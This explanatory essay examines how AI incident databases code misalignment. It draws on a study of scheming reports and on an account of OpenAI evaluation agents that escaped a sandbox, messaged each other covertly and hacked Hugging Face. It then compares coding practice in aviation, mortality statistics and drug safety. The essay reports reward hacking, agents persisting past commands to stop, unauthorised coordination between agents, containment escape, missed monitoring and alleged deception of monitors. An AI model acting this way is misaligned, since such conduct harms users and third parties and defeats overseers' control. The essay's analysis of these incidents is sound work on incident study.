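The number of incidents in subdomain 4.3 is a poor measure of manipulation, despite the subdomain's name, because it also covers plagiarism, impersonation for money, and humiliating or sexual images. A case where someone makes a fake nude image of a classmate is coded under the same subdomain as one where someone uses a chatbot to talk a pensioner out of her savings. If a chatbot manipulates a user without anyone intending it to, the incident should be coded under a different subdomain.

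Some of these labels have already changed. Between an earlier and a later version of the page on the AI Incident Database, the number of incidents in domain 7 fell from 270 to 261, while the number under malicious actors rose from 157 to 283. The database grew over the same period, so at least nine incidents must have changed domain or left the data. That is more than the largest possible number of incidents in 7.1.

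### Is misalignment rare, or is it under other labels?

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) provides the best evidence against the explanation that the count is low because deployed AI systems are seldom misaligned. The study looked for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, but also counted cases of misalignment or covertness alone.

The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from X that matched their search terms and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model removed most of the irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of its evidence. After removing duplicates from the 895 posts that scored at least 5, they had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. The AI Incident Database included only a small fraction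 of these incidents.

In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. The highest-scoring incident involved both manipulation and misalignment. An agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post accusing a volunteer maintainer of prejudice after he rejected it. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which contained no explicit request for anything like this. The researchers call the response manipulative and contrary to the owner's intentions.

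Misaligned behaviour is therefore not rare in absolute terms. But 516 of the 698 incidents (74%) got the minimum score of 5, which means the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the post had a credibility problem. Most of the harms were limited or easy to reverse, so many incidents might not meet the AI Incident Database's requirement of harm or credible near harm. The researchers also don't know how many conversations went well, so they can't calculate how often models misbehave.

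The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the study, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. The researchers say that more capable models, wider use of agents or changes in what people report could explain the rise. AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users’ control, research finds* reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, which also monitors X, counted more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. June's figure must have been well below 319, so either the numbers fell in the spring or the two counts aren't comparable.

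These findings suggest that many incidents are missing from 7.1 because they never reach the database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that news coverage favours emotive human stories and measurable harm. A deleted inbox is less likely to make the news than a death, even though the inbox's owner can often give much better evidence that the agent disobeyed.

The other explanation is that misaligned behaviour reaches the database but gets another label. *RiskNet* offers a partial test because it allows several MIT subdomains per incident. If the single-label rule were the main reason for the low count, 7.1 should be much more common in *RiskNet*. But it is not among the six most frequent subdomains there, which range from 7.3 at 19.8% to privacy compromise at 5.9%.

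This makes it less likely that misalignment is hidden in a large share of incidents, but its share in *RiskNet* could still be up to seven times the 0.8% ceiling in the AI Incident Database. The score of the model that labelled *RiskNet* fell from 0.58 to 0.37 when the researchers gave each subdomain equal weight. The model therefore seems to have done worst on rare subdomains, and it could easily miss most cases of 7.1.

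Even a small overlap would change the count of misalignment incidents. If 5% of the 253 incidents in 7.3 also involved misalignment, they would add about 13, more than the most that 7.1 can now contain. Chatbot cases in 5.1 could add a few more. The large 4.3 category would probably add less, because deepfake tools often do what the scammers using them want.

How researchers label an incident also depends on what they are looking for. Shaffer Shane and colleagues discuss a lawsuit over a murder-suicide, apparently the Connecticut case in the OECD monitor. They suggest that if ChatGPT validated the man's paranoid beliefs, this could be misalignment with OpenAI's rules, though they don't consider it a clear case of scheming. Adam Raine's parents also allege that ChatGPT validated harmful thoughts over a long period, but his record is filed under over-reliance. Nobody has reread a random sample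 of incidents in 5.1 and 7.3 to see how many also fit 7.1, so we don't know how many misalignment incidents are filed under those two codes.

### When a coder should withhold the label

Calling an incident misalignment is usually a claim about its cause, and news reports rarely support such claims. If a coder with only those reports chose 7.1 for the Raine case because of the alleged design choices, the coder would turn one side's argument in a lawsuit into a data point. Later researchers might then cite the number of 7.1 incidents as independent support for that argument. And if the MIT domains are a list of harms, as Sidhu and colleagues treat them, 7.1 is an odd entry because it usually describes a cause.

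Better evidence about behaviour doesn't remove the difficulty. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had screenshots and transcripts. Two people scored 52 posts and reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, usually called substantial agreement. Yet the researchers call the line between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred". An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood the request, forgotten it or put finishing the task above following the request.

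The researchers told their model to assume a mundane error when in doubt, a precedence rule that favours 7.3 over 7.1. The rule is sensible for individual cases, but it undercounts misalignment whenever some of the doubtful cases are real misalignment. They expect mundane explanations to become less plausible as models improve. If so, coders will give the benefit of the doubt less often, and recorded misalignment could rise even if the rate of misaligned behaviour stays the same.

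How much evidence a coder needs also depends on which part of the MIT definition they follow. The title of 7.1 refers to an AI "pursuing its own goals", which is hard to establish without tests or information from the developer. But the text below it covers systems that act in conflict with ethical standards or with what users want, and says only that such behaviour "may" come from training. A coder who follows the title will almost never use the label based on a news report, while one who follows the text could apply it to nearly any chatbot that encourages self-harm.

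On the stricter reading, the model that coded the Raine case was right not to choose 7.1. But "over-reliance" also implies that the harm had a particular cause, how much Adam trusted the chatbot, and his parents dispute that this was the main problem. "Lack of capability" implies that a system pursued the right goal but failed to achieve it. A cautious coder should want evidence for these labels too, but a form that requires one domain gives the coder no way to record that the cause is still unknown.

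## Do post-mortems avoid the problem?

A post-mortem, an organisation's own account of what failed and what it will change, can include every cause its writers find. OpenAI's post-mortem on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, describes at least six. But other people still faced the choice of a main cause when they summarised the event, classified it or sued over it.

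### The break-in

In early July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. AI agents that should have worked alone found a way to leave each other messages. Without human direction, they then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July.

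METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

### How the two companies explained it

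Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, treats the event as a security breach by an unknown attacker. The company fixed what it called "the root vulnerability", rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and improved its alerts. These were sensible repairs for the victim. But a coder who read only this account would probably have put the incident under malicious actors, and nobody could have learned from it that a developer needed to change how it trained a model.

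OpenAI's explanation changed over time. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) filed the event under "Security" and called it a "security incident during model evaluation". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) put misaligned behaviour first, with four patterns:

- reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend
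- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication between agents
- agents adopting goals from one another

As with GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI traced part of the problem to behaviour that its training had rewarded. It also described missing safeguards and slow responses. It has monitors that read a model's written reasoning but hadn't run them on this evaluation. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, according to the technical report published with the post-mortem, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it.

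OpenAI doesn't settle on one main cause. It calls cheating "a primary driver" and the agents' persistence "another key driver", and places the message boards "at the heart of this incident". Its plan has separate parts for security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, so every group of causes gets a remedy.

Even so, one summary in the technical report is narrower than the full account. OpenAI attributes the misaligned behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. This omits the missing monitors and the missed warnings, which were the company's own failings. The omission may be innocent, since the sentence comes from a section on the models' behaviour, but anyone who quotes it alone will leave out the part staff played. Journalists can instead emphasise the company's failings. *OpenAI saw warning signs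 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) puts the missed warnings in its headline and mentions the possible role of training further down.

### What were the agents trying to do?

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how ExploitGym was scored, rather than to steal answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got it.

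OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The two explanations suggest different fixes. If the agents were stealing answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. If they had tasks that nobody could do honestly, it would help more to remove those tasks or reward agents for reporting them as impossible. OpenAI now plans to do more of the latter.

Its own figures support METR's emphasis. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved, since (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

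A faulty test is only part of the explanation. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their "peers". Some other agents refused to take part.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a dispute over which of these facts should define the event. Some experts suggested that OpenAI had botched its test environment, which would make the event a failure of containment. The essay argues that a misaligned AI went rogue, and that treating the event as anything else misses the point. Both labels fit, because a better test environment would have prevented the break-in, but the agents would still have tried to get out.

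### What the databases recorded

On 24 November 2026, four months after the event, the AI Incident Database's page for *Incident 1604* had 12 reports, a description and a timeline, but no labels from any taxonomy. The description attributes the escape to a software vulnerability and doesn't mention misalignment, so it implies that the incident belongs in the category of security breaches during testing. It suggests no remedy beyond fixing the vulnerability.

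The 12 reports could support several different labels. Hugging Face describes an intrusion, OpenAI writes about misaligned models, and a New York Times article reports that top executives had ignored warnings from two employees months earlier. If the MIT tracker codes this incident, its language model could reasonably assign misalignment, lack of robustness or governance failure, but it can assign only one.

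The database's editor has already had to make a similar choice. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts 148 new incidents into ten groups whose sizes add up to 148, so each incident has one group. The group "agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse" includes the Hugging Face break-in, an agent that reportedly tried to delete a researcher's emails despite commands to stop, and a phishing operation that allegedly used Google's Gemini. A reader interested in misaligned agents would have to separate them from tools that did what criminals wanted. Atherton warns that the groups are editorial and don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs.

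The OECD monitor has the opposite problem, with at least 11 entries covering all or part of the break-in. The monitor's four-day limit on collecting articles probably explains many of them. Some entries followed new facts. For example, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (OECD, 2026) covers a second victim, and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026) covers the agents' months of coordination.

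All 11 entries list "robustness and digital security" among the AI principles at stake, and each lists one other principle. The table shows how many entries have each combination of labels.

| Other principle | Harm types | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Economic or property, reputational | 5 |
| Safety | Economic or property, reputational, human or fundamental rights | 1 |
| Safety | Other | 1 |
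| Privacy and data governance | Economic or property, reputational | 1 |
| Privacy and data governance | Economic or property, reputational, human or fundamental rights | 1 |
| Accountability | Economic or property, reputational | 2 |

The labels imply a security failure, for which the obvious remedy is better security. They don't include a cause. The entries differ on whether the event harmed anyone's rights, and someone who counted entries could count one break-in 11 times.

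Some of the OECD's entries also combine the break-in with other events. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) includes the takeover of a German programming site, and *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) includes cases involving Meta and Anthropic. Another OECD entry, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), reports that OpenAI paused its work to improve safety, so part of the remedy was recorded as another incident. The summary of the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) reports breaches at several companies, but according to the model's explanation, no harm was realised and the event is a hazard.

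### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. A lawsuit needs a defendant whose conduct a court can punish or change, so Bonta had to attribute the attack to the company's decisions. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

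*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state alleges violations of its Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance. The state does not claim negligence, although the alleged conduct sounds like it. California seeks court orders to end the practices, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, repayment of improperly obtained money, and surrender of any resulting profits.

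California's complaint also uses misalignment as evidence that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that the company's models cheat, ignore instructions and try to deceive monitors. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Both sides accept that the models misbehaved, but OpenAI presents this as a research problem shared by the whole industry, while California presents it as a danger that the company knew about and misdescribed.

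Alabama's attorney general had used a different label in August. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls the event a "data breach" and blames a lack of oversight. The agents did access five customer datasets, as Xinhua reports, but a response designed for data breaches would address only a small part of what went wrong.

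### A framework for several causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to investigate incidents without starting from a main cause. An investigator first lists possible causes in three groups, treating each as a hypothesis:

1. System factors are choices in how the developer built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning method, its standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to users and tools.
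2. Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as an unclear or impossible task, a tool with too many permissions, or malicious text on a web page.
3. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think like people. These errors are closest to the harm, and they arise because of system and contextual factors.

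The investigator then looks for records that could test each hypothesis. To check for system factors, the investigator needs training documentation, records of changes, and logs from the surrounding software. Checking for contextual factors requires the user's instructions, any outside content the agent read, and details of its tools, including their permissions and errors. For cognitive errors, the main evidence is the agent's written reasoning and a log of its actions, though the written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. The investigator may also need access to the same version of the model to re-run the event.

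Some of this information, such as the exact model version and the tools involved, belongs in every incident report. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep the more sensitive records, such as full logs, and give them to investigators on request.

The public accounts of the Hugging Face break-in support factors in all three groups.

| Group | Factors in the public accounts | Records needed to check them |
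|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training rewarded cheating and probing; OpenAI had not applied its product safeguards | Training documentation, records of changes, software logs |
| Contextual factors | Impossible tasks; a shared tool that let agents communicate; software flaws; credentials exposed online | Task instructions, tool settings and logs, the message board |
| Cognitive errors | Wrong beliefs about scoring; treating another agent's go-ahead as permission; continuing with actions they recognised as out of bounds | Written reasoning, logs of actions |

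A factor can belong to more than one group. OpenAI believes the agents' unauthorised communication came from training some agents to work together, which is a system factor. The shared tool that made the communication possible is a contextual factor. Ezell and colleagues would put a factor in whichever group best helps to find a fix, or in both.

None of the framework's three groups covers how a developer's staff respond to warnings, so the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue has no obvious place in it. An investigator who used only these groups could describe the agents thoroughly and miss what California's lawsuit is mostly about.

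### Is there a root cause?

People don't always mean the same thing by "root cause". Hugging Face identified a flaw in its own software as the "root vulnerability". METR has called for independent root cause analysis, which The Decoder reports would examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs.

The objection to naming a root cause is that every cause has earlier causes, so whoever names a root cause has chosen where to stop tracing them back. The break-in shows how much that choice matters.

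| Question | Answer | Who stresses it | Fix it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why could the agents enter Hugging Face's servers? | Flaws in its software | Hugging Face | Repair the flaws and replace credentials |
| Why could they reach the internet? | Flaws in the test environment | Experts who blame the sandbox | Stronger isolation |
| Why did they keep trying to cheat? | Impossible tasks and wrong beliefs about scoring | METR | Remove or repair the tasks |
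| Why did they go beyond their task? | Training had rewarded similar behaviour | OpenAI | Change the training |
| Why did nobody stop them sooner? | Missing monitors and missed warnings | California | Court orders and penalties |

Each party stresses a cause that it was in a position to see, fix or sue over. All five answers can be true, and asking what would have happened without each factor doesn't identify one main cause. The break-in might not have happened if Hugging Face's software had been sound, if every task had been solvable, or if staff had stopped the evaluation in June. When removing any one of several factors would have prevented an incident, it isn't useful to call one of them the root cause.

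OpenAI had already tried fixing one cause. Agents compromised an internal system on 26 June, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI's staff blocked the routes they knew about and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. The repair, which treated the problem as a software flaw, had lasted about a day. This doesn't prove that training was the root cause, because better monitoring might also have prevented what followed.

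The usual reply is that an organisation can't fix everything at once. Engineers have limited time, and a team that receives a list of 12 contributing factors may do a little about each and finish nothing. That is a good reason to rank the fixes, but the ranking doesn't have to match a ranking of causes. It depends on how much time and money each fix takes, how quickly it works and how many other incidents it would prevent.

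OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The company already had these safeguards, so using them more widely could be a good first step even if training contributed more to the behaviour. They would help less in tests that remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, so OpenAI would still need to work on training and isolation.

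A long list of remedies doesn't show which ones matter most. OpenAI's plan has four parts, and an outsider can't tell which one the company would protect if it ran short of time or money. A post-mortem that ranked its fixes and gave reasons would be more useful than one that named a root cause. Regulators can ask for such a ranking and still require a full account of the causes. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, required both a "root cause analysis" and a description of "the factors that contributed".

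### What outsiders can't check

METR was much better able to examine what the agents did than why OpenAI's models were disposed to do it. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether the planned remedies would help. Anyone deciding whether misaligned training or poor oversight was the main cause would need answers to these questions.

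Within its scope, METR had unusually good access. OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. To check how complete the set was, METR searched it for the origins of 100 random messages, and concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. But METR couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR reports that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One of the marked redactions concerns how the main model was trained and used.

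The analysis had another weakness. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found no case of it lying to them, but they couldn't rule this out. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

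Several of OpenAI's most important claims therefore rest on its own analysis, including that cheating and probing increased during training and that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitors for its review. If the deployed monitors share those improvements, the second claim is weak evidence about what they would have caught in July.

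Outsiders also can't tell how typical the break-in was. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If so, at least two-thirds of the incidents were missing from the public record, and labeling the disclosed ones differently would not have revealed the rest.

People outside OpenAI hold some independent evidence. Hugging Face has more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction in September, which OpenAI called consistent with activity it was already investigating. These sources can confirm what the agents did outside OpenAI, but not how the company trained them or why staff let the evaluation continue. California could obtain OpenAI's records on both questions through the subpoena it served on 30 September. But the state is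 now a party to the lawsuit and has its own reasons to prefer one cause over the others.

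## What have other safety fields learned about coding events with several causes?

People who compile statistics on air accidents, deaths, drug side effects and crime have all had to decide how to code an event that fits several categories. Most now record several and choose one only when a table needs it. The share of cases that a single label leaves out varies widely. The FBI's old rule for counting crimes left out less than 5% of any type of offence it covered, whereas the usual rule for causes of death leaves about three-quarters of the American deaths for which a certificate mentions diabetes out of the diabetes count.

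### Aviation's shared categories

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of government officials and industry leaders, share a list of categories for accidents and incidents. *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), by the CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team, lists 36 categories, including "other" and "unknown", and coders can give an event as many as apply. If an engine fails and the pilots then lose control, coders should enter both. The team explains that preventing accidents requires people to investigate, record and analyse "every pertinent element".

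Coders resolve many overlaps by following the notes under each category. They enter both categories when ice on the wings leads to a loss of control, or when a controller's mistake brings two aircraft too close together. They use "runway excursion" whenever an aircraft leaves the runway, even if something else caused it. They can use the category for fire after impact only alongside another category.

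Under some notes, coders can enter only one category. They use "controlled flight into terrain" if pilots fly a working plane into a hillside without realising it, and "loss of control" if the pilots lose control first. This loses no information, because the plane can't have been both under control and out of control when it hit. But when a system failure directly causes a loss of control, coders enter only the system failure, unless the failure was "less severe", in which case they enter both.

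That distinction can be hard to apply. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the left engine of a UPS cargo plane came off during takeoff from Louisville in November 2025, and the plane hit the ground, killing 14 people. If the pilots lost control, a coder would have to judge how directly the loss of the engine caused this to decide whether to enter one category or two. Two coders who agreed on everything that happened could therefore record the accident differently.

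The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) is more concerned about complexity. According to its *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*, a relatively simple coding scheme greatly improves data quality. The ATSB adds a category only if people commonly report that kind of event, or if it is rare but important.

The CAST/ICAO team also keeps a dated list of changes to its categories. Coders put a passenger's heart attack under cabin safety until October 2013, and since then they have put it under a new medical category. An analyst who sees cabin events fall that autumn can find the reason in the list. Coders used to file bird strikes under "other", and the team suggests that users relabel those old records.

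### One accident under three systems

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 struck birds as it approached Muan airport in South Korea. It landed with its wheels up, slid off the end of the runway, hit a concrete-reinforced mound that held an antenna, and burst into flames. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died.

Under the CAST/ICAO notes, a coder could give this accident at least five categories, each of which raises a different question about prevention.

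| What happened | Category | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| The plane struck birds | Bird | How can airports keep birds away? |
| It landed with its wheels up | Abnormal runway contact | Why were the wheels up? |
| It slid off the runway | Runway excursion | Could anything have stopped it sooner? |
| It hit a mound on airport land | Aerodrome | Why was there concrete beyond the runway? |
| It caught fire | Fire/smoke (post-impact) | Could more people have survived the fire? |

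If a mechanical fault kept the wheels up, the coder would add a system failure as well.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, takes a different approach. It collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, mostly about incidents that could have been worse. If the Jeju Air plane had stopped just short of the mound and the crew had reported it to a system like this one, analysts using NASA's *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) could have listed the birds, the airport, the aircraft and human factors as contributing factors. They would then have chosen a primary problem from nearly the same list.

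The list of primary problems has one extra option, "ambiguous". An analyst who can't tell whether the airport or the crew mattered more can choose it and still record both as contributing factors. The MIT AI Incident Tracker has no equivalent option for domains.

CAST's charts give each fatal accident a single principal category, although a group of experts separately assigns accidents as many of the shared categories as they need. Boeing's summary shows one fatal accident under "bird" from 2016 to 2025, with 179 deaths, which must be the Jeju Air crash. The chart has no column for airport design. Someone using it to decide what to fix would think of bird control and could easily miss the concrete structure the plane hit.

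Boeing explains that principal categories have helped industry and governments focus their efforts, and that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) uses them to see whether risks are changing and safety measures are working. These are good reasons to chart each accident under one category, but not to record only one, and aviation records can include several.

### The same fault under two labels

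Assigning each accident a principal category can separate accidents that share a cause. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

Boeing's regional tables show that CAST gave the two crashes different principal categories. Eastern and Southern Africa had only one fatal accident in the decade, the Ethiopian Airlines crash, which killed 157 people and is listed under system failure. Asia and the Pacific, the region that includes Lion Air, had no fatal accidents under system failure. The Lion Air crash must therefore be one of that region's two accidents under loss of control, since the region's other categories (birds, turbulence, leaving the runway and an obstruction on the runway) don't fit.

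Either label is reasonable, because the software caused the loss of control. But an analyst who counted fatal system failures would find only one of the two crashes, and could conclude that the problem had happened once. If both records had listed both categories, the analyst would have found both crashes. Investigators did connect the crashes, because they read much more than the labels.

The shared CAST/ICAO categories, which the expert group assigns separately from CAST's principal ones, also affect which accidents are counted. Boeing leaves accidents categorized as "unknown" out of its summary to match the industry's focus on high-risk categories. Air India Flight 171 crashed in June 2025, killing 241 people on board. The expert group still categorized the crash as "unknown" when Boeing published its summary, so the summary shows 67 onboard deaths for 2025 instead of 308. The same edition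 added a 2016 EgyptAir crash that killed 66 people, because the group had recently moved it from "unknown" to "fire". Admitting that a cause is unknown is sensible, but the accident should still appear in the total while people look for the cause.

### Deaths and the underlying cause

On a death certificate, a doctor lists the chain of conditions that led to the death, from the immediate cause back to the one that started it. A separate part lists other conditions that contributed. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that started the chain or, for a death from injury, the accident or violence that produced the injury. Coders use detailed rules to select the underlying cause, and can overrule the doctor if the order on the certificate is medically implausible.

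Most national tables of causes of death count only this underlying cause, so each death appears once and the rows add up to the total number of deaths. The WHO chose the start of the chain because public health can do the most good by stopping the chain from starting. If an elderly man falls, breaks his hip and dies of pneumonia in hospital, the underlying cause is the fall.

Jiao and colleagues used the opposite rule for AI incidents involving children. Their coders chose the failure most directly involved in the harm, a rule that would count the man's death as pneumonia. Neither rule is wrong, but a researcher who compared the two sets of figures would be comparing the starts of some causal chains with the ends of others. Coders who applied the ICD's rule to the GPT-4o flattery incident would choose the training rewards over the flattering replies, if they knew about the rewards.

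Counting deaths only by their underlying cause can miss many that involve diabetes. People with diabetes often die of heart disease or kidney failure, and doctors often list the diabetes only as a contributing condition. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, diabetes was the underlying cause of about 103,000 American deaths in 2021, but about 399,000 death certificates mentioned it. Counting only underlying causes therefore leaves out 74% of the deaths in which diabetes was recorded. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to an infection, is similarly undercounted because an earlier infection or injury usually started the chain of events that led to death.

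The larger figure may include deaths where the doctor listed diabetes because the patient had it, without strong evidence that it hastened the death. It also misses deaths where diabetes contributed but the doctor left it off the certificate. The figure therefore can't be read as the number of deaths that better diabetes care would have prevented. Coding every condition removes the distortion from choosing one, but it doesn't correct errors in the certificates.

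### When the selection rule changes

Death statisticians have also measured how changing the rule for choosing a cause affects trends. The United States moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the ICD in 1999. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD-9 and ICD-10* (Anderson et al., 2001) compared codes for the same 1996 deaths under both editions, then divided the new count for each cause by the old one to get a comparability ratio.

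For influenza and pneumonia, the ratio was about 0.70. The new edition more often treats pneumonia as a consequence of another condition on the certificate, so about 30% of these deaths, on balance, moved to other causes. The same change of edition raised the count for Alzheimer's disease by more than half. A plot of the published figures across 1999 would show a sudden fall in deaths from influenza and pneumonia and a sudden rise in deaths from Alzheimer's, even though the new edition changed only how deaths were coded.

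An analyst can use the ratio to make old and new figures comparable. If coders attributed 1,000 deaths to pneumonia under the old rules, they would have attributed about 700 to it under the new ones. The ratio is an average, so it may not suit a year with a different mix of patients. The method only requires coding one set of events twice, so a repository can use it whenever its instructions or coder change.

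### Splitting a death between its causes

Some researchers want every cause to count without counting any death more than once. They use fractional weighting, which gives each death a total weight of 1 and divides it among the causes on the certificate. The weighted count of a cause is the sum of the shares it receives:

weighted count of c = Σ (share of each death assigned to c)

The simplest scheme divides each death equally among the causes on the certificate, so if it lists heart disease, diabetes and kidney disease, each gets a third of a death. Another scheme gives half to the underlying cause and divides the other half equally among the rest. If heart disease were the underlying cause, it would get 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. Under either scheme, the weighted counts for all causes add up to the number of deaths.

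Piffaretti and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*, tried several weighting schemes on French death certificates from 2010, which listed an average of 3.4 causes. One scheme gave weight only to the underlying cause and to contributing causes outside the main chain of events leading to death. It produced death rates more than 20% higher than under the usual method for five groups of diseases, including mental disorders, skin diseases and the group that contains diabetes. People often die with these conditions, but the conditions less often start the chain.

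Fractional weighting makes the category totals add up to the number of incidents, but it doesn't recover how many incidents involved each cause. In the second year of the invented example of manipulation and misalignment, splitting the 32 mixed incidents equally gives 30 + 16 = 46 for manipulation and 8 + 16 = 24 for misalignment, although misalignment was present in 40 incidents. Assigning each mixed incident by coin toss would give the same figures on average, but with random variation.

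The shares are also easy to misread. Assigning a third of a death to diabetes is a counting convention. It doesn't mean that curing diabetes would have prevented a third of that death, or that diabetes was a third as important as everything else combined. The shares also depend on how thorough the doctor was. Under equal weighting, two causes on a certificate get half a death each, and adding another condition cuts each share to a third. If doctors became more thorough, the weighted count for heart disease could fall even though just as many people died of it.

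Fractional weighting is useful when someone needs shares that add up to 100%, for instance to divide a budget or draw a pie chart. Counting every record that includes a problem is a better way to find out how often it is present.

### Drug safety and scattered symptoms

Regulators and drug companies code side effects with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. It sorts medical terms into 27 system organ classes, such as heart disorders or infections. A term can belong to several classes but has only one primary class. "Influenza", for example, belongs to infections and to respiratory disorders, and its primary class is infections. MedDRA assigns primary classes so that each term is counted only once in a table of all side effects by class.

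MedDRA has explicit rules for choosing the primary class. A disease normally goes in the class for the part of the body where it mainly shows itself. Congenital conditions, tumours and infections are exceptions that go in their own classes wherever in the body they occur. Cysts and polyps are the main exception to the tumour rule. If a term fits more than one of these three classes, congenital conditions take priority over tumours, and tumours over infections.

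This discards far less information than single-label coding of AI incidents, although the two sound similar. Each term has one primary class, but a report about one patient can include many terms. If a drug gives someone a rash and damages their liver, a coder records both, and they appear in two different classes. The dictionary also keeps each term's secondary classes, so a specialist in lung disease can still look up influenza.

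The dictionary's maintainers also assign each term's primary class once, for all coders. Two coders may disagree about whether a patient had influenza, but if they both choose that term, their records get the same primary class. In the MIT tracker, the coder has to resolve the overlap for every incident and may resolve it differently each time.

The organ classes can still scatter the evidence for one problem. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, can cause wheezing, hives and low blood pressure. If nobody writes "anaphylaxis" on the report, these symptoms go under respiratory, skin and vascular disorders. A safety officer who looks at the classes separately might see a few unremarkable cases in each and miss a dangerous drug.

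MedDRA deals with this through standardised queries, which are tested lists of terms that may point to the same medical problem, whichever classes the terms belong to. Most queries have a narrow version, limited to terms that very probably indicate the condition, and a broad version, which adds terms that might. The broad version finds more real cases but also more false ones, which someone then has to read.

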